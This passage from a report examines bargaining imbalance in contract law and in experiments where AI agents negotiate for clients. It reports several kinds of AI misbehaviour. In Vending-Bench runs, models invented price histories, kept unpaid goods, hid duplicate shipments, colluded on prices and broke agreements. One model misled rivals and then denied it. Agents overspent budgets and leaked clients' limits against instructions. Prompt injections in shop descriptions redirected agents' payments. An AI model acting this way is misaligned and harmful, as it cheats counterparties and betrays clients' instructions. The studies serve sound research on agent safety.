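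There is some evidence that fiduciary duty improves financial advice. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, compared American states with different laws and found that the duty raised the risk-adjusted return on deferred annuities, a retirement product, by about 0.25 percentage points. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied a federal proposal to extend the duty to brokers who advise on retirement accounts. Sales of high-cost variable annuities fell by 52 per cent after the proposal, though other changes might explain part of that fall. A federal appeals court struck down the resulting rule in 2018.

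Some agreements are safe from challenge only if the weaker side had independent advice. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords held that a bank must take steps to ensure that a wife who guarantees her husband's business debts understands the risk. The bank can normally do this by getting confirmation from a solicitor who has advised her. A lawyer who read clause 27 would probably have asked what "the contractor's rates" meant. But the confirmation protects the bank even if the advice was poor. If the stronger side also reasons far better than the lawyer, the weaker side could end up with a bad deal that is harder to challenge.

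**Cooling-off periods.** A buyer can cancel some contracts within a set period without giving a reason. American federal rules allow three business days for many sales made at the customer's home, and European Union law allows fourteen days for most contracts made there or at a distance. This would give the homeowner time to show the contract to someone else, away from the salesman. It would not help if nobody spotted clause 27 before the period ended, since the bill arrives twelve years later.

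**Listed unfair terms.** A 1993 European directive says that an unfair term in a standard consumer contract does not bind the consumer. It lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a seller raise the price without letting the consumer cancel if it becomes too high. Clause 27 looks similar, because the contractor chooses the rate and the homeowner cannot cancel. A national court that has the necessary facts must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer doesn't raise the point. Some countries ban certain terms outright. But a list can only cover terms that its drafters anticipated, and a contractor who wrote a fixed charge of $12,000 into the contract would avoid the example about price increases.

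Most of these protections also depend on someone taking the dispute to court. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) found in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* that clauses people had not read when they signed still affected them badly when they later discovered a deception. A homeowner who reads clause 27 after signing may conclude that she agreed to it, and pay the bill instead of suing.

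### Treaties with Native nations

American courts read treaties between the United States and Native nations as those nations would have understood them when they signed. In 1854 and 1855, Governor Isaac Stevens of Washington Territory negotiated treaties with tribes of the Pacific Northwest in Chinook Jargon, a trading language of about 300 words. The tribes gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with all citizens of the Territory".

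More than a century later, the state of Washington argued that these words gave the tribes only the same chance to fish as everyone else. By then, other fleets could catch most of the salmon before they reached the tribes' fishing places. In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the tribes had kept a right to a share of the fish. It reasoned that the United States had "presumptively superior negotiating skills" and a better command of the language the treaty was written in, and so had a responsibility not to take advantage of the tribes. The tribes could take up to half of the available catch, or less if a smaller share would provide a moderate living.

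This comes closer to a remedy for cognitive asymmetry than the ordinary rule on ambiguity, because the court asks what the weaker side believed it was agreeing to. But the tribes waited more than 120 years for the decision, which came from a court of the government they had bargained with.

Courts cannot use the rule to add promises that a treaty does not contain. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that an 1868 treaty did not require the United States to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo. Congress can also override a treaty if it makes its intention clear. Finally, courts need evidence of what the weaker side understood. If neither the talks nor the circumstances show that it had any view about a contingency, a court has little to enforce.

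### When software negotiates the contract

In *Game Over* (2024), legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller considers whether AI will make bargaining fairer, starting with the hopeful case. Software could estimate each side's alternatives to a deal and make bluffing harder. If both sides can see the whole range of possible agreements, an even split is an obvious place to settle, and they can reach it quickly.

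He expects large firms to prevent this. They negotiate so often that specialised software pays for itself, and they have the data and staff to improve it. A firm that knows the other side's disagreement point better than the other side does can offer slightly more than that point and keep nearly all the surplus. Even if both sides had the same information, a large firm could shift the range of possible agreements in its favour before the talks began, by finding better alternatives for itself or making the other side's worse.

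Eidenmüller's main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot from Pactum to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. Suppliers chose from scripted options, such as accepting different payment terms in return for longer notice before Walmart ended the contract. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, and Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent on the spending it negotiated.

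This is weak evidence that software lets a large firm take nearly everything. The saving was small, more than a third of the suppliers did not agree, and Walmart was already a powerful buyer. His argument about alternatives is stronger because it doesn't depend on who has the better software. A good AI adviser could tell the homeowner that clause 27 is a bad term, but it couldn't give her another contractor to choose from.

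The law generally treats an AI agent as a tool of the person or firm that uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the homeowner's agent accepted clause 27, she would probably be bound by it, though she could still rely on the rules on ambiguity and unconscionability. Firms are responsible for their software too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

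The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. One optional provision covers actions by an automated system that its user could not reasonably have expected. The other party may not rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This would help the homeowner if her agent mistakenly agreed to pay ten times the normal price. It would help less with a clause whose cost neither she nor her agent could work out, because the agent's acceptance of that clause would not have been unexpected.

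Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could apply to an AI sales agent that tricks a homeowner, but whether it covers one that tricks her software is less clear. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, published model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The rules would treat the assistant's actions as the consumer's own, and consumer protection law would still apply. They are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

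If such assistants read every term for their users, careful buyers could become the majority, and sellers would have more reason to offer good terms. But a seller that could tell which assistants check badly might save its worst terms for them, much as the drivers in Athens picked out passengers who did not know the fare.

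## Negotiations between stronger and weaker language models

Two language models can negotiate the same sale hundreds of times, and a researcher can replace the model on one side while keeping everything else the same. The researcher can then test the effect of a gap in reasoning, which the laboratory experiments with people could not do.

### Prices when one side has the better model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. Talks could last up to 30 rounds. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

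The choice of seller affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was buying, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller, but when it was selling, changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 points. GPT-3.5 probably gave large discounts to any buyer, so a skilled buyer could gain little more.

Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak model costs its user by first having DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, play both sides, then replacing it on one side with a weaker model. They compared 39 negotiations that every pair completed.

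| Weaker model | Change in price when it buys | Change in price when it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages measure lost revenue, and the percentage loss of profit is larger. Suppose a car costs a dealer $16,000 and sells for $18,800 when the two sides are equally capable. If a weak model sells it for 14.1 per cent less, the price is about $16,150, and the dealer's profit falls from $2,800 to about $150.

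Larger models from the same family also got better deals in both roles. But newer models have since replaced all nine models in the main experiment, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in current models.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models in trades of real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the employees' behalf, without consulting them again.

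The company ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

The agents made 782 trades across all four markets, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, while the median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

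People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. The company randomly assigned the models in the mixed markets, so chance differences between the employees are unlikely to explain the results. But it could not randomise which trades took place, and notes that Opus may have looked better partly because it found better opportunities.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

A client who gets a poor price may still gain from the trade, but some models accepted deals that their instructions told them to refuse. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent. As sellers, they agreed to prices below cost in 7.9 and 5.8 per cent of cases respectively. Most of the other models broke these limits less than 3 per cent of the time.

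The model o3 got the best prices overall, but it exceeded its budget in 2.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also closed unusually few deals, which may have helped it stay within budget.

Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that the researchers examined, the seller often asked for the budget early, the buyer revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match. A rich client may do badly even if the buyer keeps the budget secret, because the models bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 points lower with the budget that most favoured the seller than with the one that least favoured it.

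Checking an offer against a budget takes a single comparison. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a contract that requires more calculation. A shop buys stock from a supplier, and they negotiate over the number of units and the total payment. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. The shop knows whether customers will want about 40 units or about 80, while the supplier knows only that the two cases are equally likely. They can alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree.

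The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the main results with an equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. In the prompts, they gave both agents the profit formulas and told them to reject any contract that would lose money.

In the main test, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself. The three weakest models, one from each company, accepted loss-making (individually irrational) contracts in 19.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the companies' strongest models.

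A buyer with all the facts can make this mistake. Suppose the shop expects demand to average 40 units, give or take 10, and orders 40. If it assumes it will sell them all, it expects to take in $2,400. But it will have unsold stock about half the time, so it will sell only about 36 units on average and take in about $2,160. If it pays $2,300 for the order, it thinks it will gain $100, when it should expect to lose $140.

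In 109 of the 138 irrational agreements, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. In the other 29, the supplier sold below cost. Liang and Xu note that the models made both kinds of error while using confident strategic language, so a client who read the conversation for signs of doubt could easily miss the errors.

The failures were concentrated in two models that do not reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted irrational contracts in 36.2 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the weakest tier, can reason at length and accepted them in 2.9 per cent. The two non-reasoning models were also the oldest, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

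Each model faced a copy of itself, so the 19.2 per cent figure does not measure how often a strong model can exploit a weak one. The rate in such a pairing could be higher if the stronger supplier looked for contracts that the weaker shop misjudges, or lower if it made more sensible offers that left less room for error.

Better models nearly eliminated losing contracts in this game, which suggests that a client with a good current model can at least check that a contract this simple isn't a losing one. But a model that negotiates two numbers without mistakes could still make them with a sixty-page contract, particularly if a stronger party wrote it.

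### Capability, maker and instructions

Liang and Xu tested unequal partners from the same company by pairing GPT-5.2, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each combination.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, got a larger share of the surplus than GPT-5-mini in both roles. As a seller, it took longer to reach a deal and earned an average of $931, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. The gap in capability barely reduced the total surplus and mainly affected how the models divided it.

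These results don't support a general rule that a weak seller loses more than a weak buyer. Upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained a buyer 10.4 points and a seller 6.7 points when the opponent was GPT-5-mini, but gained a buyer 2.7 points and a seller 14.4 points when the opponent was GPT-5.2. In Anthropic's market, a stronger buyer and a stronger seller affected the price by about the same amount.

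Comparisons between companies are less straightforward. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then paired the strongest models from different companies:

| Model | Average share when buying | Average share when selling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
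| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max was a better buyer than GPT-5.2 but a much worse seller. Gemini-3-Pro beat both, but divided the surplus almost evenly with a copy of itself. Its opening offers claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus. The copy could match these offers, but the other models did not.

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker predicts who gets the surplus more reliably than the model's capability does. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measure capability by a model's place in its maker's range, and two companies' best models may not be equally capable. When Qwen3-Max was the seller, the two sides together captured less of the total surplus, and it was the seller in all three loss-making contracts in these pairings. Its low share may therefore reflect poor skill at selling as well as a different style. But when it traded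 with a copy of itself, the two captured almost all of the possible surplus, so a general lack of ability does not fully explain the low share.

A client cannot tell from a model's overall reputation how well it will do in a particular role against a particular opponent. Among one company's models, however, the stronger one got better terms in every direct comparison here.

The instructions can matter more than either the model or its maker. Each agent in this game had a discount factor, which set how quickly a deal lost value to it. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar is worth 90 cents after one more round, and with 0.4 it is worth 40 cents. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67 per cent when the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, and about 26 per cent when the roles were reversed. That gap of roughly 40 points is more than twice the 17-point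 gap between the best and worst pairings of models.

The person who sets up an agent can choose this number, and it need not match how much the client really loses from delay. An agent that appeared less patient than its client sometimes even got a better result. In the experiment, however, both agents knew each other's number and had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, a client could not confirm that the other side was as patient as it said.

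In Anthropic's market, people who asked their agents to haggle aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to what people earned or paid.

Models in the strongest bargaining positions gained less than theory predicts. When the seller is very patient and the buyer is impatient, the buyer's equilibrium share is about 13 per cent of the surplus, but buyers in the self-play tests got 40 per cent. With the positions reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share is 91 per cent, but buyers got 71 per cent. This tendency towards an even split currently limits how much the side with an advantage takes, but later models may not share it.

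### Numbers without words

A stronger model might gain an advantage from the offers it makes or from the messages it sends with them. Liang and Xu repeated the self-play test with agents that could only make, accept or reject numerical offers. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the agents captured 92.8 per cent of the possible surplus, down from 95.4 per cent.

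Removing the words changed the division for some models. GPT-4o-mini's share as a buyer rose from 39.8 to 64.1 per cent, and GPT-5-mini's from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. The buyer's share fell by about 5 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and about 4 for Gemini-3-Pro. The other five models showed no clear change.

Liang and Xu report that the differences between companies persisted. This holds for the strongest models, where the buyer's share was 40.5 per cent for OpenAI, 50.2 for Google and 91.0 for Alibaba. But if all three models from each company count equally, OpenAI's average rises to 52 per cent and Google's falls to 46, so the ranking of the companies depends on whether all their models are counted or only the strongest.

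This test shows that a model can consistently treat one side better without using persuasion. Because both sides were the same model, the test cannot show whether a ban on conversation would protect a weak negotiator from a strong one.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about capability in *LLM Rationalis?*. They had four small or older OpenAI models negotiate over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, which splits the $10,000 surplus evenly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, came closest to the human result, at $228,500.

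Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better. But they again had each model negotiate with a copy of itself, so any gain it made as the buyer was also its loss as the seller. Two copies can split the gains evenly whether they negotiate well or badly. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a stronger model gets more when it negotiates with a weaker one.

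The study provides further evidence that weak agents give away their clients' positions. Sellers using three of the four models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, although they were instructed not to. The models also failed to adjust when the researchers gave one side a better alternative or more time. A client who is entitled to better terms because she can easily walk away may not get them if her agent ignores this advantage.

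### Whether the losing side notices

After the trading ended, Anthropic showed its employees their results from all four markets and asked what they thought. They still didn't know which market was real or that a weaker model had represented some of them.

They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. On another seven-point scale, satisfaction with deals was about 0.2 points higher under Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

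Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their overall results, 17 preferred the market where they had Opus and 11 preferred the one where they had Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35 per cent of the time.

The company infers that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, but 28 people are too few to establish it. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to detect a difference. Even if 70 per cent of all such users would prefer Opus, a sample of this size would fail to show that preference about half the time.

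The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret. Haiku treated its clients unfairly both as sellers, because it sold too cheaply, and as buyers, because it paid too much. If the two ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, the two kinds of complaint would cancel out, and the average could be close to 4 even if many people had noticed the unfairness.

The amounts were also small. People in the real market made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so Haiku's worse prices would have cost someone about $14 in total. People also ended up with different goods in each market, and someone who got a book she wanted might reasonably care more about that than about a few dollars. One agent made a mistake unrelated to price when it bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

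The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues, and one told his agent that he didn't want to seem like a haggler. They may have trusted the agents more than most people would, and cared less about money. But they probably knew more than most people about the faults of language models, and they could compare four sets of results side by side. An ordinary customer sees only the deal her agent made, so she is less likely to notice that a better agent would have got more.

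A client can detect some losses without such a comparison. She can see that her agent went over budget, and she could quickly calculate that the shop's $2,300 order loses money on average. But if her agent sells a bicycle for $38 and she would have accepted $30, the deal passes every test that uses only her own values. She might have been able to get $65, but to find that out she would need to know what the buyer was willing to pay or how a better agent would have done.

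### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities can ask for something in return for meeting them. If a car buyer cares most about getting a black car, a dealer who doesn't mind which colour he sells can offer her one at a higher price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this.

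Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave some agents a ranked summary of what the other side wanted and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each agreement from 0 (no better for a party than walking away) to 1 (the party's ideal result).

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Failed talks |
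|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, but more of the talks failed. The seller's score also fell, although that drop is small enough to be chance. Telling the buyer what the seller wanted made little difference to either.

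The agents understood the information but failed to use it. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers correctly identified the seller's main priorities in their written reasoning more than 70 per cent of the time. Yet when a seller gave the buyer her preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead, so the seller was not paid for the concession. The final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

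When both agents had to write down what they would give and ask for before making each offer, their offers looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of failed talks rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

The main experiment used Qwen3-235B on both sides, and the researchers repeated it with DeepSeek-R1. It tests the value of information between equally capable models, so it doesn't show what a stronger model would do with the same information. But it somewhat weakens the worry that a firm whose software has information about the other side's position will take nearly all the surplus, because the software must also use that information to make better offers, and these models couldn't do so reliably.

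Depending on that failure would be risky for a weaker party. In the supply contracts, Gemini-3-Pro already directly used information about each side's patience in its opening offers. A more capable negotiator could also infer a client's priorities from her messages without receiving a list.

### Invented prices and broken agreements

Most of these experiments end when the two sides agree, but *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has each model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets its own prices. Some simulated suppliers overcharge or change the terms after making an attractive offer. The model is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

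Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up histories of the prices it had paid and misstated terms a supplier had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

A supplier can find unpaid goods or duplicate shipments by comparing its own deliveries with its payments, but an invented price history is harder to expose because the customer holds the true record. Suppose a supplier asks for $1 a can but would accept 70 cents. If the customer falsely says that it has always paid 75 cents, the supplier may agree to match that price. It still makes a profit, so it has no reason to think anything went wrong, but it has lost up to 25 cents a can.

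Models broke promises to each other too. In a July 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. It then charged $2.14 itself, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

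A machine could earn more by undercutting the agreed price. If three machines each sold 100 bottles at $2.15, each would earn $65, but a machine that charged a cent less and took all 300 sales would earn $192. The victim could see the breach at once from its own sales and wrote an angry email the next day. But nobody enforced the agreement. When Opus 5 cut its own price to $2.14, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5, and the management did nothing.

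*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals. These were agreements to fix prices, so keeping them would have hurt the vending machines' customers. The breaches are still evidence that a model may treat a promise as a way to influence the other side's next move. A weaker party that checks the terms of a deal with such a model learns little about whether the model will keep it.

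Futurism reports that an earlier Claude model deliberately misled its competitors by directing them to expensive suppliers, then denied this several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short.

Newer models have not become steadily more honest in this test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as an improvement on earlier Claude models that had deceived others, and Claude Fable 5 as a step back. The prompt may encourage this conduct, since each model is told that only its bank balance counts. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models act when rewarded only for profit than of how they treat other parties in general.

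Newer models didn't always make more profit. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by its predecessor, Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. These balances also depend on what a model stocks and how it sets prices, so they only roughly measure how well it bargains.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026 in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the test and remembered details of the paper describing it. When a supplier went out of business, it assumed somebody had staged the failure, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it haggled weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, because the test does include dishonest suppliers, but it could not tell them from the honest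 ones well enough to buy in bulk from anyone.

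## Tests of safeguards in automated negotiation

A client may never find out that her agent bargained badly, so she has reason to decide before the talks begin what it may say and sign. Software can check each message before the other side receives it, compare the final contract with a budget, or help her understand an offer well enough to judge it herself. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, mostly with small or older models.

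### Checking each message

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, one agent earns two points for each unit of good A and one point for each unit of good B, and the other agent's values are the reverse. Together they earn 400 points, the maximum, if each takes all of the good it prefers, but only 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum, if they split both goods evenly.

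Some pairs of agents negotiated in free conversation. Others had to make offers in a fixed format that stated the proposed shares, the turn and the deadline. In a third condition, a program also checked every message before delivering it. It sent back messages that broke a rule, such as offers made after the deadline. If a message broke no rule but looked suspicious, for instance because an agent offered itself a worse deal than it had just proposed, the program delivered it with a note.

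Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two older models from Meta. The last two columns cover only the trials in which the software recorded an agreement.

| Model and condition | Reached agreement | Average share of possible total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, structured offers | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
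| Llama 3.1 8B, structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured offers | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

With structured offers, 100 per cent of negotiations ended in agreement without any checking, but free conversation led to agreement almost as often. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations in which Llama 3.1 had apparently failed, they found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed. The fixed format may therefore help mainly because software can read it reliably.

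Checking made the results more consistent. It cut the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 from 15.2 to 8.3 points, although most of that drop only reversed the increase caused by structured offers. The drop for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be due to chance.

None of these figures measures how the agents divided the points. The two agents earn 300 points in total whether they split them evenly or one takes everything. The program checks only whether a message follows the rules, so a manipulative argument in the correct format gets through. Because both agents in each trial ran the same model, the experiment cannot show whether checking protects a weak negotiator from a strong one.

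### Why a truthful rule did not produce truthful bids

The two models also took part in a sealed second-price auction, in which no bidder can gain by misreporting how much it values the item. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the agent with the highest value won all 30 trials with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

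The auction's rules guarantee that honesty is a bidder's best strategy, but a model still has to recognise this and act on it. In this auction, Llama 3.1 lost nothing by its mistake, because any bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65 if the others bid honestly. Against rivals with valuations closer to its own, the same habit could make the agent miss a bargain or overpay.

A client who looked only at the results would think both models had bid perfectly. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could replace the model behind its agent and change how it bids without anyone noticing. The program between the agents cannot detect this because it doesn't have the value each bidder places on the item. The client knows what value she gave her agent, so her own software could compare each bid with it.

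In a third task, three agents had six rounds to agree on how to share out five jobs, and all three had to accept an identical list. They succeeded in only one of 24 trials. The researchers ran out of computing quota before finishing, and found that their code gave agents the same strict instructions in every condition. The result is therefore little use as evidence about the safeguards.

### Checking the final contract

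Weak models sometimes exceed their budgets or accept contracts that lose money. A program could block many of these deals by comparing the price with a limit. Albayaydh and Zhao define a similar test, which checks that neither side ends up worse off than it would be without a deal, but they report no results for it.

A budget check would still let many poor deals through. Suppose a repair to the homeowner's solar panels is worth $1,000 to her, and she tells her agent to pay no more than that. The first electrician to reply asks for $900. The price passes the check, the agent accepts, and she gains $100. An hour later, another electrician offers the same repair for $450, which would have left her $550 better off. If the repair costs the first electrician $400, the surplus from his deal is $600, and he keeps $500 of it.

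She would do better to have the agent collect several quotes before it accepts one than to lower the limit to $500. The lower limit would have ruled out the $900 quote, but if no electrician will do the job for less than $600, she would go without a repair worth $1,000 to her.

Agents might not wait to compare offers unless something forces them to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or contractors. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the model most willing to consider later proposals, chose the first 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent of the time in the contractor market. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are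 no better, but an agent can't know that without waiting to see them.

When a search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, one of which may make the first proposal. A marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline and then show them together, which would remove the advantage of replying first.

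Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some descriptions cited fake awards or reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which here meant text disguised as system instructions that told the customer's agent which business to choose.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injections often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business.

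Resisting manipulation did not make an agent good at comparing offers. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the rates may have changed, but a client would need to test both whether her agent resists manipulation and how well it compares offers.

A budget check would not detect the manipulation either, because a dishonest business can charge a normal price. In this market, a purchase is worth nothing to the customer if it lacks any part of what she asked for. If a $450 repair did not get the panels working, it would still pass the homeowner's budget check, and she would lose the full $450.

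### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

Even a good contract protects a client only if the other side keeps to it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could solve this problem by writing contracts that the game would enforce.

Two agents had to cross a small board of red and blue squares. One held red chips and the other blue, and each had to spend a chip of a square's colour to enter it. An agent earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it had left, but nothing if it didn't get there. The agents could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Without a contract, they failed to keep 32 per cent of them on average, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

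Before some games, the agents could negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for. In the programmed version, another model turned their agreement into a short list of squares and payers. Both agents had to approve the list, and the game then made the payments automatically. In the natural-language version, the game kept the whole conversation, and a judge model decided at each move whether the agreement covered it.

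On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 79 per cent of games with programmed contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with natural-language contracts. The judge's mistakes seem unlikely to explain the low rate with natural-language contracts, since it made only three in the 1,155 moves it approved.

Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed help with four, so they had to make further trades during the game. Agents with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 trades per game, compared with 3.0 for agents with programmed contracts. They also cited the contract in 94 per cent of their refusals to trade, compared with 74 per cent under programmed contracts. These agents seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it covered everything they needed.

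### Whether enforcement made the division fairer

On other boards, one agent could finish alone but the other needed help. Programmed contracts about squares raised the dependent agent's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the independent agent's. In 49 per cent of cases, the two agents agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares.

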